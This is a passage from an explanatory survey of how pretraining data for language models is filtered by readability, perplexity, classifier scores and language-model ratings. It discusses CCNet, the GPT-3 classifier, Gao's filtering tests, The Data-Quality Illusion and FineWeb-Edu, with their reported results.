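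The models trained on difficult stories wrote about as coherently as those trained on easy ones, and reached coherence slightly sooner. Models of the same size trained on ordinary web pages wrote less coherently. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick think this is because both sets of stories came from templates and so contained far fewer distinct n-grams than web text. Across their datasets, the number of distinct n-grams predicted how well a model learned, but readability did not.

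This is strong evidence that easy words were not responsible, but it doesn't mean developers should look for text with few distinct n-grams. The models were coherent only when they wrote the kind of story they had trained on. Text with little variety is easier to learn partly because it contains less, and a general-purpose model has to handle everything the templates left out.

Velasco and Roque had a language model simplify 2 billion tokens of educational web pages, paragraph by paragraph, which left 1.71 billion tokens. They then trained models with 28 million to 500 million parameters on either the original or the simplified text. After further training on seven language tasks, the two groups scored about the same. Without it, the models trained on simplified text did better on grammar, and those trained on the original did better on world knowledge and on keeping track of things mentioned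 in a passage.

Models trained on the simplified text may have done worse on knowledge because the text contained less of it. In one example, the writer of the original paragraph is sitting in an office, which the simplified version leaves out. About a fifth of the simplified paragraphs scored below 80% similarity to their originals on an automatic measure of meaning. In an earlier experiment, Agrawal and Singh (2023) found that harder text such as Wikipedia trained better models than easier text such as children's books. But Velasco and Roque point out that those collections differ in much more than difficulty, including the range of topics they cover.

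Flesch's formula is also only a rough guide to what people find readable. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick compared several measures of readability with teachers' ratings of about 5,000 passages. Classic formulas matched the teachers' ratings better than measures of grammatical structure did, but a language model's ratings matched them much better than either.

*Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (2026) suggests another difficulty. Flesch-Kincaid is a closely related formula that turns the same two ratios into an American school grade. Under topic models, which are statistical models that treat a document as a mixture of subjects, each with its own vocabulary, the grade of a long text depends only on its mix of subjects. If real pages behave roughly the same way, a limit on the grade would act as a limit on subject matter, and it would exclude even clearly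 written long pages on biochemistry.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, it is the exponential of the average loss:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token n)]),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token, having received the ones before it. Suppose that each word is one token and that a model reads "Bees live in hives". It gives "Bees" a probability of 0.002, "live" 0.25, "in" 0.8 and "hives" 0.25. The four losses are about 6.21, 1.39, 0.22 and 1.39. Their average is 2.30, and exp(2.30) is about 10. On average, the model did as well as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words each time.

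If the last word were "Paris" instead, and the model gave it a probability of 0.000025, the perplexity would rise from 10 to 100. Both sentences are true, since people do keep bees in Paris, but the second is more surprising. A true remark can have high perplexity because it is original, and clichés usually have low perplexity whether or not they are true.

Repetition also lowers perplexity, because a line is easier to predict once it has appeared several times. *Scaling Language Models* gives this as a reason not to rank pages by the probability a model assigns them. Even a model trained only on good text can assign high probability to bad text.

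### CCNet: sorting pages by likeness to Wikipedia

Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, nevertheless used perplexity to sort Common Crawl. Their pipeline, built at Facebook, worked in four steps:

1. Remove paragraphs that also appear on other pages. These made up 70% of the text.
2. Identify each page's language, and discard the page if the language is unclear.
3. Compute perplexity with a 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia in that language. A 5-gram model predicts each token from the four before it, so it is very fast but can't follow an argument from one paragraph to the next.
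4. Split the pages in each language into three equal parts. The head has the lowest perplexity and the tail has the highest, with the middle between them.

Journalism and other well-written text tended to land in the head. Lists of keywords had high perplexity, as the researchers had hoped. But the tail also contained good text whose vocabulary differed from Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and posts from specialised forums. Wenzek and colleagues therefore kept all three parts and let users choose which to use.

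CCNet tested the ranking by training separate word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, on the head, middle and tail. The embeddings were then used to answer analogy questions. In English, accuracy was 77.9% for the head, 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail. The order was the same in Polish, though the gaps were smaller. These results support using the ranking to choose data for learning what words mean, but they are weaker evidence about data for training a model to write.

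The researchers also compared the head with Wikipedia. They trained BERT, an early kind of language model, on each and tested whether it could tell if one sentence follows from another. In English, BERT was 85.0% accurate when trained on the head and 82.8% when trained on Wikipedia, with roughly similar amounts of text (21 and 16 gigabytes). Pages selected for resembling Wikipedia were better training data than Wikipedia, at least on this test. The most likely explanation is that they covered a wider range of subjects and styles, which the perplexity score does not measure.

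### The trusted source behind the score

Perplexity is not a purely intrinsic feature, because although a program needs only the text and a model to compute it, the score also depends on what the model was trained on. CCNet's model was trained on Wikipedia, so the beekeeper's page has to read like Wikipedia to get a good score, though it doesn't have to appear there. If the model had been trained on forum posts, many of the posts in CCNet's tail would probably have moved to the head. Wenzek and colleagues released code for making this kind of change.

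CCNet therefore uses Wikipedia as a reference set, so its score relies on trust in Wikipedia's editors even though it ignores a page's own source. One way to avoid this is to train the model on a random sample of the dataset being filtered, but that changes what the score means. *Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) points out that the score measures how closely a page resembles curated text if the model was trained on that text, and is closer to an estimate of the page's difficulty if the model was trained on the same mixture the page comes from.

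### Pruning experiments: the most predictable text is not the best

In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the most predictable pages, those with the lowest perplexity, are also the highest in quality. They took 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl that had already been through basic filters and scored the text with models of various sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. Then they kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of it, from the bottom, middle or top of the perplexity range, and trained a new model on each selection.

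Training on the most predictable text gave the worst results, especially when a larger model had done the scoring. Text of middling predictability gave the best results. A small model trained on the middle half of the data had a perplexity about 1% lower on held-out web text than a model trained on all of it. In a larger training run, a random selection also beat the full dataset in some cases, but selection by perplexity did better than random selection at every size.

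These results seem to contradict CCNet's, where the text with the lowest perplexity was best. This may be partly because Marion and colleagues started with cleaner text. Part of CCNet's tail is keyword lists and other junk with high perplexity, and basic filters would already have removed much of that from their data. The choice of reference model doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the middle of the perplexity range was also best when the reference model was trained on Wikipedia. However, the best selection by a model trained on Wikipedia did beat the best selection by one trained on Common Crawl, by 0.69%.

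Marion and colleagues judged most of their models by how well they predicted more text from the same crawl. This favors selections that resemble the whole crawl, as the middle of the range probably does. Ankner and colleagues judged theirs by 33 question-answering tasks. They scored documents with a 125-million-parameter model, kept half of the data and trained 1-billion-parameter models on it. They used the Pile, which is mostly curated, and Dolma, which is mostly web pages. The results below are average accuracy, adjusted for guessing so that random answers would score 0 and perfect ones 100.

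| Data kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Half with the lowest perplexity | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Half with the highest perplexity | 15.62 | 14.52 |

The most predictable half was again the worst, by a wide margin on the Pile. But the best half depended on the dataset. The middle half gave the biggest improvement on Dolma but scored slightly lower than no selection on the Pile.

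The experiment also casts doubt on the way Marion and colleagues compared their models, because test perplexity can rank the better model lower. On both datasets, the best selection improved the model's answers to questions but made it worse at predicting held-out text from the original dataset. On the Pile, for instance, test perplexity rose from 7.83 to 8.51.

The advantage can shrink with more training. When Ankner and colleagues trained on five times as many tokens, the advantage fell from 1.51 points to 0.84 on Dolma but hardly changed on the Pile.

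### Comparing two models instead of one

A later method, *ScalingFilter* (2024), scores each document by comparing its perplexity under two GPT-2 models, one with 124 million parameters and one with 774 million. The larger model predicts almost every document better, but the size of the improvement varies. The method treats a large improvement as a sign of quality, on the theory that good text contains structure that only the larger model can learn. Repetitive text should therefore score poorly, because even the small model predicts it well.

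Models trained on the selected text were 1.12 points more accurate on average than models trained on text selected by ordinary perplexity, and 0.62 points more accurate than those trained on text selected by a common kind of classifier. Both differences are small. *ScalingFilter* also classes perplexity filtering as "reference-free", because the developer doesn't supply examples of good text. But OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, so the scores depend indirectly on which pages Reddit's users voted for.

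### One threshold for every genre

A single limit on perplexity or repetition can exclude good text in some genres, such as song lyrics. A song with three four-line verses and a four-line chorus sung four times has 28 lines, and 12 of them (43%) repeat earlier ones, which is well above Gopher's limit of 30%. C4 would probably delete most of the lines too, because lyrics seldom have full stops.

The same problem affects the results on the Pile. Selecting the half with the highest perplexity nearly doubled the share of two of its web collections, and cut the shares of code, physics and mathematics papers, and medical papers by at least two-thirds. Code and technical writing are often easy to predict because they follow strict conventions, but that doesn't make them poor training data. Part of the improvement in the table may therefore come from replacing specialised sources with web pages,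 which would fit the earlier result that RefinedWeb beat the Pile on everyday tests. In a larger model with 3 billion parameters, the same selection raised the average score from 18.63 to 20.67 but lowered the score for arithmetic, logic and other symbolic problems from 4.88 to 2.91.

Developers have made some allowance for this. Wenzek and colleagues set a separate perplexity threshold for each language because they had trained their English model on 534 megabytes of Wikipedia and their Gujarati model on only 12, which made the raw scores hard to compare. They did not set separate thresholds for news, forums and blogs within a language. Gopher's developers applied their quality and repetition rules only to MassiveWeb. They exempted books, news, code and Wikipedia, which together supplied about two-fifths of the training data, because of where these texts came from.

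## The GPT-3 classifier: scoring pages by likeness to trusted text

CCNet scores a page with a model trained only on Wikipedia. In 2020 OpenAI instead used a classifier filter for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. It trained the filter on two collections, one of trusted text and one of ordinary web pages, and the filter scored each new page by how likely it was to belong with the trusted text. Many of the best-known training datasets since then were built using some version of this method.

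### How the filter scores a page

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, explain that they built the filter because Common Crawl tended to be worse than curated datasets, even after light filtering. It works in four steps:

1. Take WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from the web as examples of good text, and unfiltered Common Crawl pages as examples of everything else.
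2. Turn each document into a list of numbers by hashing its words. A formula assigns every word to one of a fixed number of slots, and the program counts how many of the document's words fall into each slot.
3. Train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that learns a weight for each slot, to tell the two groups apart.
4. Use the weights to give every page in Common Crawl a score between 0 and 1.

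If x₁, x₂ and so on are the counts in the slots, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and b is a constant, then

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))).

The counts ignore word order, so a page with its words shuffled would get the same score as the original. The beekeeper's page would score high if words such as "hives" and "treatment" are more common in the trusted collections than on the web at large.

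Nobody checked that the Common Crawl examples were bad, and some must have been excellent, since the archive includes the BBC and many textbooks. The classifier therefore learned to tell trusted text from average web text, which is not quite the same as telling good text from bad.

### A random threshold

Most filters keep every page above a fixed score. Brown and colleagues instead drew a random number for each page and kept the page if

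random number > 1 − score.

The number came from a Pareto distribution, in which most draws are small and a few are very large. The parameter α controls how rare the large ones are. The software matters here, because there are two versions of the distribution. The classical one starts at 1, and since 1 − score is never more than 1, it would let practically every page through. OpenAI used a function from NumPy, a mathematics library, and NumPy's documentation explains that it draws from a shifted version that starts at 0. In that version, the chance that a draw exceeds x is (1 + x)^−α. Putting 1 − score in place of x gives

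chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)^−α.

OpenAI set α to 9, which gives these chances:

| Score | Chance of keeping the page |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.75 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 1 | 100% |

Brown and colleagues chose 9 to match the scores the classifier gave WebText. They wanted mostly high-scoring pages, but also some that were unlike the trusted collections. Low-scoring pages can still make up a large share of the pages kept if the crawl has enough of them. If a crawl has 10,000 pages that score 0.1 and 100 that score 0.9, the filter will keep about 31 of the first group and 42 of the second.

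The filter and the removal of near-duplicates together cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a reduction of 98.7%. OpenAI still trusted the filtered pages less than the collections it had used as examples. The filtered pages made up 82% of the available tokens but only 60% of the tokens GPT-3 was trained on. GPT-3 trained on each Wikipedia article 3.4 times on average, but on less than half of the filtered pages. Source credibility thus affected the training data through both the filter's examples and how often OpenAI used each source.

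The published evidence for the filter is limited. Brown and colleagues report that it lowered the loss on a range of text from outside the training data, but they give no figures or benchmark comparisons.

### Later filters with other reference sets

Later developers kept the method but changed the reference set. For Meta's LLaMA models, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to tell pages that Wikipedia cites from random web pages, and discarded every page it did not class with the cited ones. The standard became the sources Wikipedia's editors choose rather than Wikipedia's own prose, so a page can score well if it resembles a news report or an official document. Google's PaLM and GLaM models used a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites.

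LLaMA's developers put the pages through CCNet's pipeline before applying the classifier. They also took 15% of the training data from C4, after early experiments showed that combining differently filtered versions of Common Crawl improved the model. This suggests that each filter removed useful text that another kept.

The method is still in use. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extends two English classifiers to about twenty other languages and keeps the top 10% of pages by score. One classifier comes from DCLM, whose reference set consists largely of answers to questions and instructions. The other was trained on a language model's ratings. Classifiers trained on such ratings also respond to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite web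 pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, and 5% to 7% of the pages passed a threshold they had failed before.

### Gao's test of stricter filtering

If a higher score means better text, a stricter filter should produce a better model, at least until the text runs out. Leo Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested this at EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models. OpenAI had not released its data or its classifier, so Gao trained a similar one to tell OpenWebText2, the open imitation of WebText, from raw Common Crawl. He then applied OpenAI's random threshold with six values of α:

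| α | Share of pages discarded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 8 | 93% |

The first filter is so lenient because, by the formula above, even a page with a score of 0 has a 50% chance of staying when α is 1.

For each filter setting, Gao collected 40 gigabytes of filtered text, using as much of Common Crawl as needed. He trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each set and tested it on 13 tasks. Every model had the same amount of training text, so a strict filter could not produce a worse model just by leaving too little text.

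Average accuracy rose as the filter became stricter, and then fell. On several tasks the models stayed close to chance or the results were too noisy to show a trend. On most of the others, accuracy also rose and then fell, though it peaked at different points. On almost every task, at least one more lenient filter beat the strictest one.

Gao's results don't show that OpenAI filtered too much, even though its filter discarded more than any of his. The two classifiers may distribute their scores quite differently, and Gao did not expect the exact thresholds to carry over to other classifiers, datasets or tasks. His error bars also cover only the choice of test questions, not chance differences between training runs, so the general pattern is more convincing than the position of any one peak.

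### Goodhart's law

Gao attributes the fall to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. A page's score might reflect both its quality and something unrelated, such as mentions of subjects that Reddit users like. Across the whole web, pages with higher scores still tend to have better text. But the highest-scoring pages tend to combine high quality with many mentions of those subjects, so a strict filter selects for both.

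This effect alone would not usually make strict filtering harmful. If the two ingredients are independent and both follow a bell curve, the average quality of the selected pages keeps rising as the filter gets stricter, though more slowly than the score. For accuracy to fall, the filter probably has to remove something the model needs. Gao suspected that it was removing whole kinds of text that are rare in OpenWebText2, regardless of their quality.

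To check, he trained another classifier to distinguish BookCorpus2, a collection of books, from OpenWebText, and averaged its scores over each filtered dataset. Junk pages look nothing like books, so if the original filter favoured good writing in general, stricter settings should have left a larger share of book-like text. Instead the share stayed about level until the filter was discarding around 60% of pages, and then fell sharply. Gao repeated the check with abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, and found a similar fall that began earlier.

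Both falls came before the models got worse at the tasks closest to those kinds of text. Results on LAMBADA, the task closest to books, which asks for the last word of a passage, dropped only after the filter had discarded roughly another 20% of pages. Results on PubmedQA, a set of questions about medical research and the task closest to the abstracts, dropped after only a little more filtering.

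The check is limited because the second classifier distinguishes only two kinds of text. As the filtered pages become more like OpenWebText, its estimate of how book-like they are will fall almost automatically. The result is good evidence that the filter was making the data more like its reference set, but weaker evidence that this caused the drop in accuracy.

### A Pretrainer's Guide: what happens when developers remove text

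In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to measure the effects of common choices about training data. In one set of experiments, they applied the PaLM and GLaM classifier to C4 without its banned-word list. In another, they used Perspective, a toxicity classifier trained on people's ratings of insults, threats and profanity in online comments. They also reversed each filter to remove the best-scoring or least toxic pages.

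After pretraining, they trained each model further on question answering and then tested it on many question sets. The table shows the percentage change in results compared with a model trained on all of C4.

| Pages removed from C4 | Share of C4 left | All questions | Questions about books | Biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality scores | 91% | +2.5 | −2.2 | +6.1 |
| Lowest quality scores | 73% | +1.2 | −3.5 | +1.8 |
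| Lowest quality scores | 46% | +0.7 | −6.7 | +1.7 |
| Highest quality scores | 73% | −3.1 | +2.1 | −2.2 |
| Most toxic | 98% | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Most toxic | 76% | −2.0 | −0.9 | −3.3 |
| Most toxic | 61% | −2.7 | −1.4 | −2.5 |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7 | +3.8 | +0.7 |

The quality score measures something useful. Two of the filters left the same amount of text, 73%, but removing the worst-scoring pages improved the results by 1.2%, while removing the best-scoring ones lowered them by 3.1%. The mildest filter gave the largest improvement, which is consistent with Gao's results. But Longpre and colleagues did not hold the amount of text constant, so the stricter filters may have done worse partly because they left less text to train on.

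The score is a poor guide to which subjects will benefit from filtering. The classifier had books in its reference set and gives them high scores, yet every quality filter made the models worse at questions about books. Academic and biomedical text gets low scores, yet the mildest filter helped most with questions on those subjects. Longpre and colleagues don't have a full explanation and advise developers to use more than one measure of quality.

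Removing toxic pages made the models less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at recognising it and at answering unrelated questions. Removing the least toxic pages produced the best results on recognising toxicity, so a developer building a content moderation tool would do better to remove those.

More surprisingly, the quality filter made models more likely to write toxic text. Low quality and toxicity seem to be largely separate properties. Comment spam can be polite, and books in the Pile have high quality scores but also the most profanity and sexual content.

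Another set of experiments removed one kind of source at a time from the Pile. These are the changes for six of the nine sources, again compared with a model trained on everything:

| Source removed | Share of the Pile removed | Change on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 |
| Pages that Reddit users voted for | 7% | −1.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 |
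| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2 |

Common Crawl was the largest source, so removing it also left the least text. But the amount of text removed can't explain everything, since removing the books made more difference than removing a much larger quantity of code and mathematics, which had almost no effect. The results also depend on the tests, none of which involved writing programs.

Wikipedia has the highest quality scores of any source in the Pile, but removing it barely lowered the models' results. Even for questions on academic subjects, removing Common Crawl lowered the results by 5.9%, while removing the academic papers raised them by 2.2%. Longpre and colleagues think that web pages and books cover so many subjects that they make up for the loss of a specialised source. The training runs were too expensive to repeat, so differences of a few tenths of a per cent may be chance. The larger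 differences suggest that a source can be a useful standard for a filter even if other text does more to improve the model.

### The score is a ratio

Developers often justify classifier filters by saying that they would train on the reference set if it were large enough, and that the filter finds more text like it. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues at Apple and Oxford examined that claim in *The Data-Quality Illusion* (2025) and found that the filters do something different. They published a revised version in 2026 as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*.

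The explanation starts with what the score means. Suppose that someone shows a classifier equal numbers of pages from the reference set and from the web. Write p_ref(x) for the probability of page x under the reference set, and p_web(x) for its probability under the web. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x came from the reference set is

score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)).

Dividing the top and bottom by p_web(x) gives

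score(x) = r(x) / (1 + r(x)), where r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_web(x).

The score rises with r, so an ideal classifier ranks pages by the ratio r. A page can rank highly either because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare on the web. A real classifier only approximates this ranking.

Here is an invented example in which the classifier can tell just three kinds of page apart:

| Kind of page | Share of the reference set | Share of the web | Ratio | Score |
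|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 4% | 4% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Geology articles | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 0.91 |
| Articles on medieval seals | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 0.99 |

A filter that keeps only pages scoring above 0.9 would produce a quite different mix of articles from the reference set. It would discard every biography, although biographies are the most common of the three kinds in the reference set. It would also keep ten geology articles for every article on seals, although the reference set has equal numbers of each.

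In general, with a threshold t on the ratio, the filtered data follow the distribution

p_kept(x) = w(x) × p_ref(x),

where w(x) is 0 if r(x) is below t, and is proportional to 1/r(x) otherwise. The filter removes the parts of the reference set that resemble the web. Among the parts that remain, it gives the most weight to those just above the threshold.

### Better test results, worse prediction of the reference set

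Nait Saada and colleagues looked for this effect in trained models. They started from RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens, and built a separate filter for each of several reference sets. These included OpenOrca (3 million texts generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), KnowledgePile (scientific blogs and papers), a collection of mathematical web pages, and ARC-Easy, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions for schoolchildren.

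Their classifier was a logistic regression like OpenAI's, but its inputs were 384 numbers that a small language model computed for each document, instead of hashed words. They kept different top-scoring fractions of the web data and trained models with 350 million parameters on them. Every fraction had enough text to train on without repeating any, so the results reflect the selection and not a shortage of data.

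As the filters became stricter, the models generally answered more ARC-Easy questions correctly. The main exception was the mathematical reference set, where the strictest filter did worse, probably because its pages were too specialised.

If the filters worked by finding text like the reference set, stricter filtering should also have made the models better at predicting the reference set. It did at first, but for every reference set except ARC-Easy, the loss started to rise again as the filters became stricter. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages.

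The loss is a reasonable measure of likeness because, for a model that has learned its training data perfectly,

loss on the reference set = entropy of the reference set + divergence of the training data from the reference set.

The entropy is fixed for a given reference set, so any change in the loss must come from the divergence. Real models learn imperfectly, so the loss tracks the divergence only approximately. Still, the loss starts to rise for almost every reference set as the filter gets stricter, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that stricter filters keep moving the data closer to the reference text.

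To find out where the extra loss came from, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by the classifier's score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring group and sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring one. The U-shaped curve is the average of these trends. In effect, the filter had selected only part of its own reference set, as in the example with the biographies.

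The highest-scoring documents in KnowledgePile were the most similar to ARC-Easy. Further training on the top tenth improved a larger model's ARC-Easy results, while training on the same amount of text from the whole set did not. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that reference documents resembling the web are likely to be the worse ones, because the web contains so much noise. That seems plausible, but a simpler explanation may be that the filter happens to favour text that helps with school science questions. In their other tests, no reference set was the best for every benchmark, which supports the simpler explanation.

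The classifiers also picked up features unrelated to quality. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, so the classifier trained on them gave short pages higher scores. The researchers trained it on different OpenOrca documents, but the bias remained. It disappeared only when they used shorter web pages as the other group of examples, so that length no longer distinguished the two groups.

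### Importance sampling, which does copy the reference set

A developer who really wants data that resemble the reference set can use importance sampling, which draws each web page with a probability proportional to r. Multiplying p_web by r gives back p_ref. In the example above, importance sampling would select four biographies for every geology article and every article on seals, just as in the reference set. (GPT-3's random threshold would give about eleven biographies and five geology articles for each article on seals, if its classifier produced the same scores.)

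Nait Saada and colleagues compared their filters with CRISP, a method that approximates importance sampling. CRISP sorts web pages into clusters of similar text, then draws from each cluster according to how much of the reference set falls in it. As expected, models trained on CRISP's selections were better at predicting the reference set. When ARC-Easy was both the reference set and the test, they also answered more questions correctly. When OpenOrca was the reference set, however, the classifier filter led to better test results, even though the data it selected were less like OpenOrca.

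The two methods therefore suit different purposes. Copying the reference set works well if the set represents exactly what the model will have to do. If the set is only a rough example of good text, a faithful copy also includes the parts that don't help.

The researchers also tested whether filtered pages could train a better model than the filter's own reference set, even when there was plenty of reference text. OpenOrca was too small to train on without repetition, so they used it to select the top 20% of the web data and treated the result as a new, much larger reference set. A model trained directly on this set answered 50.1% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly. They then used the same set to train a new classifier and kept the top 1% of pages by its scores. A model trained on those pages answered 53.8% correctly.

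*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* presents this result as striking, given how much developers spend on expanding their best datasets. But the enlarged reference set was a fifth of a web crawl, which wouldn't normally count as high-quality data, so the experiment mostly shows that a second, stricter round of filtering helps on ARC-Easy. The experiment would be more persuasive with a large collection of edited text as the reference set. CCNet's comparison came closer to this, since BERT did slightly better after training on pages resembling Wikipedia than on Wikipedia itself.

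### Data-conditioning: a stricter test of quality

Benchmark results alone can't settle whether the scores measure quality or just suitability for the benchmark. Nait Saada and colleagues therefore proposed a test that doesn't use a benchmark. They call dataset A better conditioned than dataset B if, after the same amount of training,

loss on B of a model trained on A ≤ loss on B of a model trained on B.

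In other words, A is so much easier to learn from that it prepares a model for B at least as well as B does. This can happen because real training stops before a model has learned everything in its data. With perfect training, nothing could beat practising on B itself. Similarly, a student with one evening to study might do better with a clean copy of the notes than with a bad photocopy, even if the exam uses the photocopy. If A passes the test and there is enough of it, there is no reason to train on B.

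The researchers first tried this on web documents, controlling quality by randomly shuffling the tokens in some of them. They made a series of datasets, each with more shuffled documents than the last. Models trained on the cleaner mixtures generally predicted the dirtier ones better than models trained on the dirtier mixtures did. The exception was the dataset with no shuffled documents, probably because a model that has never seen shuffled text predicts it poorly. The pattern depended only mildly on model size between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so developers could run the test on small models, which take less compute. With more training data, the cleaner mixtures had an advantage in a narrower range of cases.

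They then ran the same test on pages sorted by a classifier that used OpenOrca as its reference set. Training on higher-scoring pages no longer generally helped a model predict lower-scoring ones. When they divided the pages into separate bands, the middle bands did best by this test. They were better conditioned than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%. A model could therefore learn to predict the highest-scoring pages better by training on average ones, perhaps because the average pages were more varied.

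This is strong evidence that the scores don't run along a single scale from noise to clean text. It is weaker evidence that they are unrelated to quality, because the test is very demanding. Data-conditioning measures differences in kind and cleanliness together, and real web pages vary in both. Shuffled documents contain little that a model can't learn better from the originals, but a low-scoring forum post may contain slang, facts and arguments that appear nowhere in the high-scoring pages. A chemistry textbook could fail the test against a collection of recipes and still be excellent training data.

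Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that developers should use classifier filters to remove bad text in bulk, not to pick out a tiny set of the best pages. Gao's results and the Pretrainer's Guide support this advice more clearly than Nait Saada's own results, where ARC-Easy scores mostly improved with stricter filtering and the model that scored 53.8% used only the top 1%. Nait Saada's group also found no clear trend in the best threshold across different reference sets, tests, model sizes and lengths of training once they allowed for noise, so developers still have to train and compare models to decide how much to discard.

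## FineWeb-Edu and QuRating: asking a language model to rate pages

Another way to build a filter is to start with a written description of a good page. A filter built from a reference set doesn't need one. The developer asks a large language model to rate some pages by the description, then trains a much smaller model to imitate the ratings, because running the large one on billions of pages would cost too much. By 2023 researchers had used GPT-4 in this way to find code that would help a beginner learn to program. In 2024 two projects, FineWeb-Edu and QuRating, applied the method to general web text and published their prompts, data and results.

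### How FineWeb-Edu rates a page

FineWeb is a dataset of 15 trillion tokens that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, filtered from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, explain how they then picked out its educational pages, which they released as FineWeb-Edu:

1. Ask Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, to rate 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.
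2. Use an existing model to turn each page into an embedding (a list of numbers). Train a linear regression on 410,000 of the pages to predict Llama's rating from the embedding.
3. Score every page in FineWeb with the regression and round the score to a whole number.
4. Keep the pages that score 3 or more.

This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. Scoring the pages took 6,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics chips.

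The prompt tells Llama to add up points one at a time:

| Point | What the page must do |
|---|---|
| First | Give some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements |
| Second | Deal with education-related material, though perhaps superficially or in a disorganised way |
| Third | Introduce key concepts from school curricula, coherently enough for teaching |
| Fourth | Resemble a textbook chapter or tutorial, clearly written and not too advanced for grade school |
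| Fifth | Be outstanding for teaching at primary or grade school, with detailed reasoning and nothing complex |

Llama then justifies the total in up to 100 words. Penedo and colleagues set the level at grade school and middle school to keep Llama from favouring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. The prompt has no criterion for accuracy.

The beekeeper's page would probably earn one or two points. It is clear and useful, but the third point depends on the school curriculum, and few schools teach children to treat hives for mites, so FineWeb-Edu would probably leave the page out.

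The regression's decisions to keep or drop 50,000 pages held back from training had an F1 score of 82%. F1 is high here only if the regression keeps most of the pages that Llama gave at least 3 points and few others. The score therefore measures how well the regression imitates Llama, but it can't show whether Llama's ratings were any good.

### Better at exams, worse at tweets

Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. A model trained on Matrix, the next best open dataset on that test, needed about 300 billion to reach the same score.

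The questions in ARC, which includes ARC-Easy, are aimed at schoolchildren. The prompt also asks for pages suitable for schoolchildren, so it isn't surprising that scores on ARC improved the most. The researchers chose a cut-off of 3 because it gave the best balance between tests like ARC and others such as HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage.

The losses are easier to see in how well the models predict different kinds of text. These are perplexities, so lower is better:

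| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia articles on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Code from GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Web pages from C4 | 12.7 | 15.6 |
| Wikipedia articles on the arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
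| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicts research papers much better, even though the prompt favors material suited to schoolchildren. It predicts tweets about twice as badly. The filter also raised the share of pages on education, history and politics and lowered the share on business, entertainment and travel.

A later test at Google found narrower gains. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) applied FineWeb-Edu's classifier to FineWeb, C4 and the Pile and trained models of three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, on 172 billion tokens each. Averaged over the nine combinations, ARC accuracy rose by a relative 11%. Scores on the other seven tests changed by no more than about 1%, and MMLU fell slightly. The researchers don't think this contradicts the original result, because they used different models and less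 training.

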